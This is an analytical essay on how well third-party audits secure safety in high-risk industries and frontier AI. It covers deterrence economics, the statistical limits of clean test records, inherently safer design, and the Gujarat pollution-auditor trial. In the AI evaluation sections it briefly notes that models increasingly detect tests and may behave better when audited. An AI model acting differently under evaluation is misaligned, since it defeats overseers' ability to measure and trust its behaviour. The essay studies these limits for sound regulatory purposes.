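# How well audit-based regulation secures safety in AI and other high-risk technologies

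## What audit-based safety regulation is

Audit-based safety regulation relies on checks against a written standard as the main proof that a dangerous technology is safe. A company designs, builds and runs its product or plant, and somebody compares the result with the standard, either before release or periodically, and reports what they found. Governments and industries use versions of this for imported food, medical devices, emissions reports, airline safety programmes and company accounts, and a growing number of researchers want it for the most capable AI systems. How much safer does checking a technology after it is built make it, and how does that compare with designing the danger out at the start?

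Audit-based regulation is appealing partly because an agency that can inspect only a small share of an industry would otherwise have to leave the rest unchecked. In 2006, some 9.1 million food shipments entered the United States, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspected 115,000 of them, a little over 1%. *Regulation by Third-Party Verification* (McAllister, 2012) cites those figures in arguing that governments should hand more of the checking to private auditors.

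### One audit, link by link

An audit is a systematic check of an organisation or product against a stated standard, ending in a reported finding. An audit prevents an injury only if five conditions hold, any of which can fail on its own: the standard covers the hazard, the auditor gathers evidence that reflects what actually happens, the finding follows from the evidence, the company corrects the fault, and the correction reduces harm.

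An audit depends first on the standard it applies. In an FDA pilot, private certification bodies were meant to audit foreign shrimp farms and processors against American food safety rules, but some auditors used other countries' standards, although the FDA had told them which to apply (McAllister 2014, *Harnessing Private Regulation*). Such an audit can be of little use to the agency even if it is careful and honest. A less visible problem arises when the standard leaves out the hazard that matters. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, killing eleven people, managers measured and rewarded personal safety and paid much less attention to systemic risk. Late changes to the well design went ahead without formal risk analysis, according to *Evaluating Safety Management Effectiveness* (Hollinger, Baker and Morell 2021), a paper from the American research organisation MITRE. A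 good score on personal safety would have been little evidence that the well was safe.

Evidence is the next weak point, because an auditor sees documents, some staff and perhaps a few hours of production. One study that McAllister cites found that auditors of agricultural suppliers mostly examined the suppliers' records and not their practices, so that an audit could confirm the existence of the paperwork and little else. (Even perfect tests, if there are few of them, will usually miss a rare failure.)

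The auditor then has to turn evidence into a judgement. In the shrimp pilot, the FDA assessed 28 audits against eleven skills it considered critical to spotting unsafe food. Auditors showed only three of these skills in a majority of the audits, and only one in all of them. Only four audits had an auditor who recognised, from observation inside the plant, deficiencies in how the plant identified and controlled hazards. The pilot was small, the auditors were new to the American rules, and some audits were mock ones staged for the FDA, so the results probably reflect untrained auditors more than auditors in general. A parallel FDA pilot with Canada on medical device factories also found training gaps, but left the agency confident that qualified auditors could do the job.

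A corrective action is the change an audited organisation makes in response to a finding. Under American meat and poultry rules, a firm whose process exceeds a safety limit must find and remove the cause, bring the process back under control, take steps to prevent a recurrence and keep the affected product off the market (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003, *Management-Based Regulation*). Without some pressure of this kind, an organisation may leave a finding unaddressed. Press reporting on American water pollution found that more than half of polluters were significantly out of compliance, while fewer than 3% of violations led to a fine or other sanction.

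A company can correct every fault an audit lists without making anyone safer, if those faults were never causing much of the harm. Hollinger and colleagues describe a compliance audit as a snapshot of which minimum criteria an organisation meets when it is observed. Their example is a hazard-reporting system that satisfies the criterion because it exists, even though staff hardly use it. They recommend separate evaluations of whether safety management works in practice. MITRE offers such evaluations, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the distinction between meeting criteria and managing safety effectively seems right.

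### Who checks, and who checks the checkers

Inspection, certification and accreditation can be confused with auditing. An inspection is a direct look at premises, equipment or behaviour, usually by a government body that can impose penalties. Certification is a certifier's formal statement, based on an audit or test, that a product or organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is a statement that the certifier is competent.

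The WaterSense label for water-efficient products, such as taps and toilets, depends on a government agency, accreditors, certifiers and laboratories, whose work shoppers don't see. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which created the label, writes the product specifications and approves accreditation bodies (three of them in 2013). Those bodies accredit certifiers, which decide whether a product meets the specification. The certifiers rely on laboratory tests, which the manufacturer's own laboratory may carry out if it meets extra requirements.

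Audits also differ by who performs them. In a first-party audit, the company checks itself. Writers disagree about what "second-party" means. Some use it for audits by a manager from another unit or from another firm in the same industry, while others use it for audits by a customer or creditor with a business interest in the result. The latter definition is more useful because it reserves "third-party" for an auditor that is neither the audited company nor its customer.

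Third-party auditors are usually closer to the companies they audit than the term "third party" suggests. Under what McAllister calls third-party verification, the law requires a company to hire an approved auditor, but the company chooses and pays that auditor. The European Union's carbon market worked this way for more than 11,000 industrial sites when she wrote. Each site gave an accredited verifier access to its data, and the verifier judged whether the site's annual emissions report was free of material misstatement, meaning an error above 2% or 5% depending on the type of site. The site then sent the verifier's opinion to its national regulator. The government supervised the verifiers and kept the power to punish.

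McAllister supports wider use of this model because private auditors have expertise that agencies lack, and a company may speak more openly to someone who cannot fine it. But she supports it only if the government is "auditing the auditors", with enforceable rules on who may be an auditor, how companies select auditors and how auditors do the work. Formal independence is not enough, because companies can shop around for a lenient auditor and auditors can profit from being lenient. Research on financial auditing, which she draws on, describes how even honest auditors can be biased. They can interpret vague standards generously, come to identify with the client's interests, and scrutinize figures less when approving them than when working them out themselves. They can also favor the client, whom they know personally, over the unfamiliar investors who may lose money.

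The public tends to expect an audit to guarantee more than the auditor's job covers, such as the absence of fraud. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses the accounting term "expectations gap" for this difference. The paper proposes third-party audits of frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. It warns that audits risk becoming rubber stamps when the audited company pays for them, and lists alternatives such as payment by insurers, a pool run by a regulator or an industry levy. It doesn't recommend any of them yet, because there is little evidence on how well they work.

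Supervising auditors properly is expensive. In the shrimp pilot, the FDA first asked six certification bodies to assess themselves, and they reported meeting most of the requirements. It then sent at least four people to each headquarters for three to five days and concluded that most of the six did not fully meet the majority of the requirements. The US Department of Agriculture's organic food programme had nine staff in 2007, and the department's inspector general later found that five of 44 foreign certifiers had never had the required on-site review. Private auditing appeals to agencies that can't afford to inspect companies themselves, but those agencies may also be unable to afford to supervise the auditors. When the EPA set up its greenhouse gas reporting scheme, it decided to verify the data itself, partly because it would have had to run consistency checks even if outside verifiers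 had already reviewed the data.

### What the rules can demand

What an audit can tell anyone depends on the kind of rule behind it. Coglianese and Lazer sort rules by the stage of a company's work at which they intervene. Prescriptive rules, which they call technology-based, intervene while the company acts, and specify equipment or steps. Performance standards apply to the output: they set a result and leave the method to the firm. Management-based regulation intervenes earlier, at planning, and requires the company to identify its own hazards, decide how to control them and keep to the plan. (Market-based instruments such as taxes and tradable permits go further in leaving things to the firm, which can choose how far to meet the goal as well as how, as *Choices in Regulatory Program Design and Enforcement* (2020) explains. They still need trustworthy measurements, hence the verifiers in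 the carbon market.)

Meat safety shows why a regulator might want the planning version. American inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which does little against microbes. Rules issued in 1996 require each plant to map its process, find the points where it can control contamination, set a limit at each point, monitor those points and keep records. Inspectors may review the plan and records and take their own samples, but the plan does not need approval in advance. The United States took a similar approach to chemical plants after the 1984 Bhopal disaster in India, which killed more than 2,000 people.

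Coglianese and Lazer argue that management-based rules do relatively well when companies differ a great deal from one another and their outputs are hard to monitor. In those conditions, no single prescribed technology suits every company, performance standards are hard to enforce, and companies know more about their risks than the regulator does. But management-based rules leave it unclear what counts as good management. An auditor can see whether a machine has a guard, and can often measure what comes out of a chimney. Whether a hazard analysis is good enough is much more a matter of opinion, so the biases described above can affect that judgment more. Audits of management plans are therefore likely to be least reliable in roughly the situations where regulators have the most reason to want such plans.

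### Building safety in

Built-in safety means design choices that remove a hazard or limit its harm before anyone uses the system. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US public health agency CDC, gives the standard ranking of workplace safety measures. Eliminating the hazard comes first, then substituting something safer, then engineering controls such as barriers and ventilation. Administrative controls (training, job rotation, restricted access) come fourth, and personal protective equipment comes last. The top three rank higher because they work without much human action, while the bottom two need continuous effort from workers and supervisors.

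In an example from the magazine Safety+Health, a worker escapes serious injury in an incident at an industrial sampling station. The investigators look at training, protective equipment and the details of the station, but nobody asks whether the worker needed to take the sample. If the sample was unnecessary, the plant could eliminate the hazard by no longer taking it. If it was necessary, the plant might switch to a less harmful chemical or enclose the sampling point before relying on better instructions and thicker gloves. An auditor whose standard covered training and gloves would also have checked those without asking whether the sample was needed.

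Eliminating hazards or substituting safer alternatives may be simplest and cheapest at the design stage, but these measures are often the hardest to fit to an existing process. A check after construction therefore comes when the best options have become expensive, and its findings will tend to push companies towards retraining and new procedures. But a standard can require a physical barrier, and a company that expects an audit may design differently from the start. Built-in safety also needs checking, because a substitute can bring new risks. Most real regimes combine built-in safety with checks, so it is useful to compare how much of the safety each provides.

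### Four meanings of "effective"

People who say that audits work, or don't, often mean different things. They may mean that the reports are accurate, that companies comply more with the standard, that fewer people get hurt, or that the public has justified confidence in the technology. The third meaning is closest to how Coglianese and Lazer use "effectiveness", which for them is a rule's impact on the social goal it serves.

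McAllister's measures of success for third-party programmes include reliability, compliance rates, the agency's capacity to run the programmes, and their acceptance by industry and the public. But acceptance is weaker than justified confidence, because reassurance alone can produce it. Auditors gave a "superior" rating to the Peanut Corporation of America, a supplier later linked to a salmonella outbreak, and the FDA then found that product tests had already shown contamination. Buyers who trusted the rating were relying on an inaccurate audit. An accurate audit can also fail to create confidence if its report is not shared.

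The evidence on audits is divided in the same way. Independent repeats of an auditor's measurements test accuracy, violation records test compliance, and counts of injuries or crashes come closest to testing harm. Very little of the evidence covers all three, and a good result on one is weak evidence about the others.

### The AI terms

An AI model is a program that has learned patterns from data and uses them to turn an input, such as a question, into an output. An AI system is the product built around a model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system. ChatGPT combines models with a chat interface, web access and other components.

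Weights are the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the model's network. Training adjusts these numbers, and they store what the model has learned. In early 2026 most outside evaluators still had only black-box access, meaning they could query a model and read its answers but not see its weights.

Pretraining is the first stage of training and uses the most computation. The developer exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model with broad knowledge.

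In post-training, developers train that base model further on chosen examples and reward desirable outputs, usually alternating this with testing until the model meets their specifications. They can work on safety at any of these stages. Filtering dangerous knowledge out of the training data roughly corresponds to elimination in the workplace hierarchy, while a filter that blocks harmful answers in the finished system is closer to a guard on a machine.

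An evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the organisation running it. An audit compares these measurements and other evidence with a standard or a company's claims. Evaluation results from before release do not reliably predict usefulness or risk in the real world, and models now distinguish tests from ordinary use more often. Developers also keep changing their systems after release. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks.

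## What an audit can and cannot establish in theory

An audit can improve safety by changing how a company behaves when it expects to be checked, or by giving outsiders evidence about how dangerous the product is. In theory, audits work fairly well as deterrents, as long as auditors report what they find, but they are much less able to show that a serious failure is rare.

### The deterrence model

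Economists usually assume that a company weighs the certain saving from skipping a safety measure against the risk of a penalty. A company that cares only about expected profit complies when the penalty, multiplied by the chance of an audit and the chance that the audit exposes the violation, exceeds the saving. *Law, public enforcement of* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2008) traces this reasoning to Jeremy Bentham in 1789 and its modern form to the economist Gary Becker in 1968.

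Suppose a safety measure costs $1 million and the fine for skipping it is $5 million. To expose a violation, an auditor has to find it and then report it, so the table below shows these two steps separately.

| Situation | Chance of audit | Auditor finds it | Auditor reports it | Fine | Expected fine | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict auditor | 50% | 80% | 100% | $5m | $2.0m | Comply |
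| Strict auditor, fewer audits | 30% | 80% | 100% | $5m | $1.2m | Comply |
| Lenient auditor | 50% | 80% | 10% | $5m | $0.2m | Violate |
| Lenient auditor, certain audit | 100% | 80% | 10% | $5m | $0.4m | Violate |
| Lenient auditor, fourfold fine | 50% | 80% | 10% | $20m | $0.8m | Violate |

The lenient auditor is as skilled as the strict one, but nine times out of ten it doesn't report what it finds. That is enough to stop the fine from deterring the company, and neither doubling the audits nor quadrupling the fine would restore deterrence. With audits at 50%, the fine would have to exceed $25 million. A larger fine also gives the company more reason to press its auditor to stay silent, so reporting might fall further as fines rise.

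In Becker's version of the model, only the product of probability and penalty matters, so a government can save money by auditing rarely and imposing very large fines. Polinsky and Shavell give several reasons for caution, of which two matter most here: a company cannot pay more than it owns, and auditors make mistakes. If an auditor clears a share *a* of violators and wrongly condemns a share *c* of compliant companies, the difference in expected fines between violating and complying is multiplied by 1 − *a* − *c*. If the auditor decides by coin flip, that difference is zero, and even a very large fine deters nobody.

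The limit on what companies can pay is also a reason to have audits. Polinsky and Shavell compare fining a firm for keeping chemicals in a substandard tank with fining it only if the tank ruptures. If the substandard tank has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 billion of harm, a fine imposed only after a rupture would have to be $10 billion. That could be many times what the firm can pay, in which case the threat of the fine would deter it too little. The expected harm from the tank is only $10 million, so an inspector who catches one such tank in five could deter the firm with a fine of $50 million. I think this is the best theoretical argument for inspecting firms before anything goes wrong when the risk is a rare catastrophe.

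Auditors rarely check everything, so the odds of finding a fault also depend on how they sample. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who examines 8 of a company's 20 controls and spots 80% of the faults in those eight. A given faulty control then has a 32% chance of being found in one audit and about a 69% chance over three annual audits. The three-year figure assumes that the auditor makes a fresh selection each year. If the auditor examines the same eight controls every time, the audits won't find faults in the other twelve, and the company will probably learn which ones those are.

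Sampling is also much better at deterring widespread cheating than a single violation. *ReplayAudit* (2026), a paper on checking outsourced AI training, uses a model in which a cheater who is caught loses the gain and also pays a penalty. If an auditor samples 10 items out of 200, one bad item has a 5% chance of discovery, and the penalty must exceed 19 times the gain to deter cheating. With ten bad items, a penalty of 1.45 times the gain is enough. This is a problem for safety, where one omission in the wrong place can cause harm.

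The simple model also treats the audit rate as fixed, while real auditors may decide how hard to look. If nearly every company complied, auditing would hardly be worth its cost, so auditors would cut back and some companies would start to break the rules again. The violation rate settles at a level that depends on the auditor's own costs and rewards, so a larger fine leads to fewer audits and leaves the violation rate unchanged. This is the "paradox of penalties" from game theory, which *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) reproduces for AI systems that check each other. Researchers dispute how well the result holds in repeated or many-player settings. A law that fixes the audit schedule prevents part of the effect, though auditors can still put less effort into each visit.

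### When the audited company pays

In 1981 the accounting researcher Linda DeAngelo combined the two steps in the table by defining audit quality as the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor both discovers a breach and reports it. *On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) summarises her account of why an auditor might not report a breach, which starts from competition. An auditor learns about a client in the first year, which makes later audits cheaper. Rival auditors therefore bid below cost to win the client and plan to recover the loss from later fees. The auditor loses those later profits if the client leaves, so the client has leverage over it from the first day.

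But DeAngelo also saw that an auditor's other clients give it a reason to report honestly, because an auditor caught covering for one client may lose the rest. Suppose all clients are equally profitable, an honest report loses the client for certain, and exposure of a dishonest one loses every client. With *n* clients, a dishonest report is more profitable only if the chance of exposure is below 1/*n*. That threshold is 0.25% for an auditor with 400 clients and 25% for one with four.

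Simunic and Stein doubted parts of this argument. They objected that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall with experience of a client, and that the link between the size of the bond and the chance of *discovering* a breach was very vague. The reputational part has found somewhat more support. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) found that auditors reported more conservatively on larger clients, the opposite of what simple dependence on fees would predict. Arruñada's *Audit Quality* (2000) likewise treats diversified fee income as the key private incentive for good audits.

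Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, so a firm that specialises in auditing them would struggle to diversify. It would therefore do badly on the calculation above, unless it had other business or somebody else paid its fees. A randomised trial in the Indian state of Gujarat later measured directly how much payment by the client biases audits.

### Work that nobody measures

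Even an honest, independent auditor can reduce safety by measuring only part of the job. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in a 1991 paper on "multitask" incentives. A worker divides limited effort between a task that the employer can measure and one that the employer cannot. If the employer rewards the measured task, the worker gives up more reward for each hour spent on the other, and so shifts effort away from it. Their best-known example is a teacher whose pay depends on test scores and who therefore neglects students' curiosity and creative thinking. If the unmeasured task is important enough, the employer may do better to pay a flat wage.

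The same thing could happen to a company's safety staff. Suppose that, under audits, an hour spent on records saves the company $100 in expected fines and prevents $50 of harm to the public. An hour spent hunting for unknown hazards prevents $300 of harm, of which the company would bear $60 and the public $240. Audits would then shift the staff from hunting for hazards to keeping records, and the public would lose $190 for each hour that moves ($240 less the $50 that records prevent). Holmström and Milgrom's argument is about tasks that compete for the same effort, as these do when staff hours are fixed. A company that hires more people to handle the audit need not cut back on anything, and some measured tasks help with unmeasured ones (good maintenance records can help an engineer spot a pattern).

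*The Audit Society* (1997), accounting professor Michael Power's book about the spread of auditing through British institutions, argues more broadly that auditors cannot watch most of the work they are asked to vouch for. They check what they can instead, often the organisation's own system of controls, and organisations respond by producing the records that make them auditable. Power argues that audits drift towards "rituals of verification" that provide comfort whether or not they reveal much about the underlying work. When an audit fails, people tend to call for more auditing, so the practice can spread without much evidence that it works.

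Power's critics can reply with the deterrence model, in which a check that catches one violation in five can still make compliance the cheaper choice if the penalty is large enough. An organisation that knows auditors will read its records also has some reason to avoid doing things that would look bad in them. But each kind of violation has its own probability of detection. If audits drift towards paperwork, the chance of catching missing paperwork may stay high while the chance of catching a dangerous design falls to almost nothing, and a larger fine will only produce better paperwork. The reply therefore works only if what auditors can check is correlated with what is dangerous. That is probably true of the temperature of a meat freezer, but much less certain for the quality of a hazard analysis.

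### What a clean record proves

An auditor can deter violations by catching them some of the time. Showing that a technology is safe requires far more, especially where a single failure could be a disaster.

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* on each trial, and a tester runs *n* trials and sees no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that the record leaves plausible, set this chance to 5% and take logarithms:

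*n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After *n* trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, because any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who were reporting operations with no deaths or complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out only death rates above about 3%, which is high for a routine procedure.

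The amount of testing needed becomes impractical when the required failure rate is very low. Civil aviation's most quoted target for critical systems is fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that even this rate implies about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the rule of three, supporting the target takes 3 billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years for a single unit or about 34 years for 10,000 units running side by side.

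Other calculations lead to the same conclusion. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* uses a slightly stricter target, a one in a billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. A single unit that just met this target would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Littlewood and Strigini find that if a system has run for any period without failure, a tester with no prior opinion should believe it has an even chance of failing within another period of the same length. A billion failure-free hours would therefore support a median time to failure of only a billion hours.

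Finding and fixing faults does not solve the problem, because testing reveals the frequent faults first. In data Littlewood and Strigini analysed from a command and control system, the total test time after 40 failures was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure, and after 130 failures it was 70 times. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once every 5,000 years of operation. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long failure-free run would show that it had not.

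A company's track record adds limited assurance. If a development method has produced ten successful products out of ten, and nothing else is known, the same kind of calculation gives the eleventh a (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 92%, chance of success. The remaining 8% chance of falling short is high for a product that is supposed to fail at most once in a billion hours.

Highly reliable systems do exist. American telephone switches containing complex software reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But engineers learned this by running many switches for a long time, which a pre-release audit cannot do. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and thought their basic message still held. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests feasible, but a simulated test is only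 as trustworthy as the simulator and the program that checks the answers. They also denied having set a universal limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and the available evidence.

### Clean tests of AI systems

The same rule applies to an auditor who holds 1,000 test conversations with an AI system and sees no harmful answers. The true rate could be zero, but the result is also compatible with up to 3 harmful answers per thousand conversations, or 3 million per billion. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that evaluation sets usually contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

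Whether a clean test result is good enough depends on the harm. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a clean run on 520 prompts, the size of the widely used AdvBench test set, puts an upper bound of 0.57% on the rate of harmful answers. If a model gives harmful answers to 1% of such prompts, it has only a 0.5% chance of passing all 520. If the true rate is 0.1%, the chance is 59%. A test of this size therefore provides useful evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones.

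Even these bounds rest on assumptions that AI tests often break. The trials must be independent, but test writers tend to produce many variations on a few templates. Kaur gives the standard correction, which is approximate. If prompts come in families of 25 with a modest correlation of 0.1 within each family, the effective sample shrinks by a factor of 3.4. The 1,000 conversations would then count as about 290, and the bound would rise from 3 to roughly 10 per thousand. The trials must also represent real use. Without some assumption linking test conditions to real use, a test with no failures puts no limit on the failure rate in deployment, because the failures may all lie in situations that the test left out.

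For AI agents, which carry out tasks over many steps, how much a clean test record establishes depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failed attempt. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four stages. Testers start the agent at each stage ten times, and it fails all forty times. They can then claim, with 97.5% confidence, that the agent has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task within a certain number of attempts at individual stages. That number is 169 if every failure in the real world sends the agent back to the beginning, but only 10 if the agent keeps its progress. The calculation also assumes that the agent is no more likely to succeed in deployment than from the testers' prepared starting points, which the test does not check.

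Auditors can learn more from the same number of tests. Jones and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, estimate how likely each query is to produce a harmful answer, even if that chance is tiny, and extrapolate from the riskiest queries to larger sets of queries. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true figure. The method is useful, but it relies on test queries and real queries coming from the same source, and a factor of ten either way is a wide margin for a catastrophic risk.

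Skilled attackers can also find harms that a fixed list of prompts misses. In a hypothetical example from Kaur, an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. One failed campaign is then about as informative as 4,400 fixed prompts that produce no harmful response, when the test is for a harm that occurs once in a thousand prompts. However, an auditor must first try the campaign on a model known to be unsafe to estimate the 90% figure, and the inference would be unreliable if the audited model detects the test and behaves better than usual. The rule of three therefore limits blind sampling but not every kind of audit. An auditor who can examine the design, the training data or the model's internals may have better evidence, though its strength is harder to quantify reliably.

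### The case for building safety in

If testing can't show that a dangerous component almost never fails, engineers can instead design the system so that a failure does little harm. Trevor Kletz, a British chemical engineer, gave this idea its best-known slogan in the title of a 1978 paper, "What you don't have, can't leak", written after the 1974 explosion at a chemical plant in Flixborough, England, killed 28 people. Engineers usually responded to large stocks of dangerous chemicals by adding alarms, valves and procedures. Kletz wanted them to ask first whether the plant could hold less of the chemical, use a safer one, run at lower temperatures and pressures, or have a simpler layout with fewer opportunities for error. He called this inherently safer design. If a plant stores no toxic gas, an auditor doesn't have to verify that the valve containing it fails only once in a billion hours.

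Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) that teams make most of the decisions that affect safety early in a project, when they choose the basic concept. Once those choices are fixed, safety staff may have little left to do but argue that the existing design is acceptable.

This worry also leads Leveson to criticize safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. People who set out to show that a system is safe will tend to look for evidence that it is, so she would rather have them look for ways it could be unsafe. Littlewood and Strigini want explicit claims about a specific system, with a stated level of confidence. In their 2011 article, they warn against retreating into schemes that only check compliance with good practice and give little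 incentive to learn. The two positions are compatible if somebody with no stake in the answer challenges the safety case, because an unchallenged case is mainly advocacy.

Design can also make checking easier. Johnson and Butler argue in *Design for Validation* that mathematical verification is feasible only for systems designed for it, for instance with few interacting parts. Littlewood and Strigini recommend putting safety-critical functions in separate, simple subsystems, and designing the surrounding system so that the software does not need to be nearly perfect. British nuclear guidelines told designers never to assume that safety-critical software would fail less than once in 10,000 demands, so any further safety had to come from other protection. By the rule of three, about 30,000 test demands without a failure would support that figure, which is a realistic amount of testing.

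### Where design falls short

That other protection helps only if it doesn't fail at the same time as the software. Butler and Finelli show this with three versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. If the failures coincide, voting may add almost no protection.

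John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption by having 27 versions of a program written separately and running each on a million inputs. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably in part because some inputs were hard for all the programmers. Ordinary testing might never reveal such a problem. In another of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. Testers would probably see no joint failures in a hundred years, and might conclude that the system was hundreds of times safer than it was.

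Designers also cannot foresee every use. Bridge builders deal with this partly through safety margins, because a bridge that holds twice the expected load will probably hold the expected one. Littlewood and Strigini explain why this works poorly for software, where a small change in the input can produce a completely different result and there is often no equivalent of "load" to leave a margin for. The problem seems worse for general-purpose AI, since its developers cannot list the tasks that users will give it. Removing dangerous material from the training data may help with hazards that somebody thought of, but it does much less for the others. How much design changes have improved safety has to be measured, and researchers have done this in several industries.

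Finally, even when safety is designed in, somebody has to check that the design rules are right and that the design follows them. Aviation, an industry known for designing safety in, has a formal procedure for this called type certification. Before airlines can carry passengers in a new model of aircraft, its manufacturer must show the aviation authority, through analysis, ground tests and flight tests, that the design meets the airworthiness rules. The authority separately approves the production system, and each aircraft must match the approved design.

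The limits of testing also affect type certification. The aviation software standard that Littlewood and Strigini quote sets no numerical error rate, on the grounds that no available method could support one with enough confidence. Instead, it gives guidance on good development practice and documentation. Littlewood and Strigini considered this guidance insufficient for the claimed level of safety. Other industries have the same difficulty. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level while recognising that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

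Type certification is an audit in the broad sense because it checks a design against a standard, but much of it happens while the manufacturer can still change the design. The timing of an audit is therefore separate from what it examines. Before training begins, an auditor could confirm only that an AI developer has a risk assessment, or could challenge the decision to include dangerous material in the training data. After release, an auditor could read the incident procedures or try to break the system. Problems are easier to fix when they are found early, but whether an audit finds them depends on how thorough it is.

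## Randomised trials of audits and inspections

In theory, a company that chooses and pays its auditor should tend to get lenient reports, and a check should change behaviour mainly when a penalty is likely to follow. Randomised trials can test these predictions because they assign companies to a new kind of check at random. Companies with and without the check should then be alike on average in everything else, so a large enough later difference between them is probably due to the check. Most of the relevant trials concern government inspections. The main trial of third-party audits took place in the Indian state of Gujarat.

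### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required plants with high pollution potential to commission an environmental audit every year. The auditor visits for about a day in each of three seasons, measures air and water pollution, and reports to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board. The rules included sensible safeguards, such as barring an audit firm from serving the same plant for more than three years in a row and letting the board strike off auditors who filed inaccurate reports. But *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that regulators, auditors and plants all agreed before the trial that the audits were unreliable.

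Audit prices supported this view. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and people in the industry said a report could cost as little as $200. Visiting a typical textile plant three times, taking the samples and having a laboratory analyse them cost about $800. An auditor who did all the work would usually have lost money, so many auditors were probably skipping measurements and making up the numbers. This is worse than the unconscious leniency that accounting researchers describe. If plants can buy a clean report for less than the samples cost, an auditor who takes the samples can't compete on price, and better training won't change that. Regulators in other fields could look for the same warning sign by comparing the usual audit fee with the cost of a proper audit.

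The trial covered 473 small and medium-sized plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half stayed under the old rules. For the other half, the researchers and the board changed four things:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees (about $900), enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
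- Staff from independent engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew the odds of a re-check, but the visits were unannounced.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Late in the second year, the colleges made unannounced re-checks at some plants audited under the old rules. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, and that 73% of the plants were between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the re-checks, only 19% were in that range and 59% were above the limit. Across all pollutants, about 56% of readings met the limit, and auditors falsely reported another 29% as meeting it. The 29% is only an approximate estimate for the whole market, because the researchers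 gave priority to plants whose auditors also worked under the new rules.

The new rules cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at once reported more honestly under the new ones, so better auditors joining the scheme can't be the only explanation for the improvement. Some false reporting probably continued. Auditors under the new rules still reported 39% of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% in the re-checks.

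About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in plants under the new rules (a standard deviation measures how widely readings spread around their average). Most of the fall was in water pollution, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. The estimate depends partly on a few plants under the old rules with extremely high readings, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. Duflo and colleagues have good reasons to think the high readings were real, since those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also far above average.

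The cleanup happened almost entirely at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. This fits the way the board punished violations, which gave only the worst polluters much reason to fear an accurate report. The board threatened closure or disconnected utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit.

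### Why nobody can separate the four parts

The trial cannot show which changes mattered, because the researchers applied them as a package. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some changes to fail on their own. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor known for leniency would keep winning business despite occasional re-checks. Without re-checks, an auditor could keep the higher fee and file the same report as before. Random assignment would not help much if the fee did not cover the cost of taking samples.

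The higher fee alone probably explains little. The researchers estimate that an auditor who switched from taking no measurements to doing the full job would spend about 26,000 rupees more, while the average fee rose by only 21,000. Many auditors therefore had a financial reason to do the full job only if they faced some risk for cheating.

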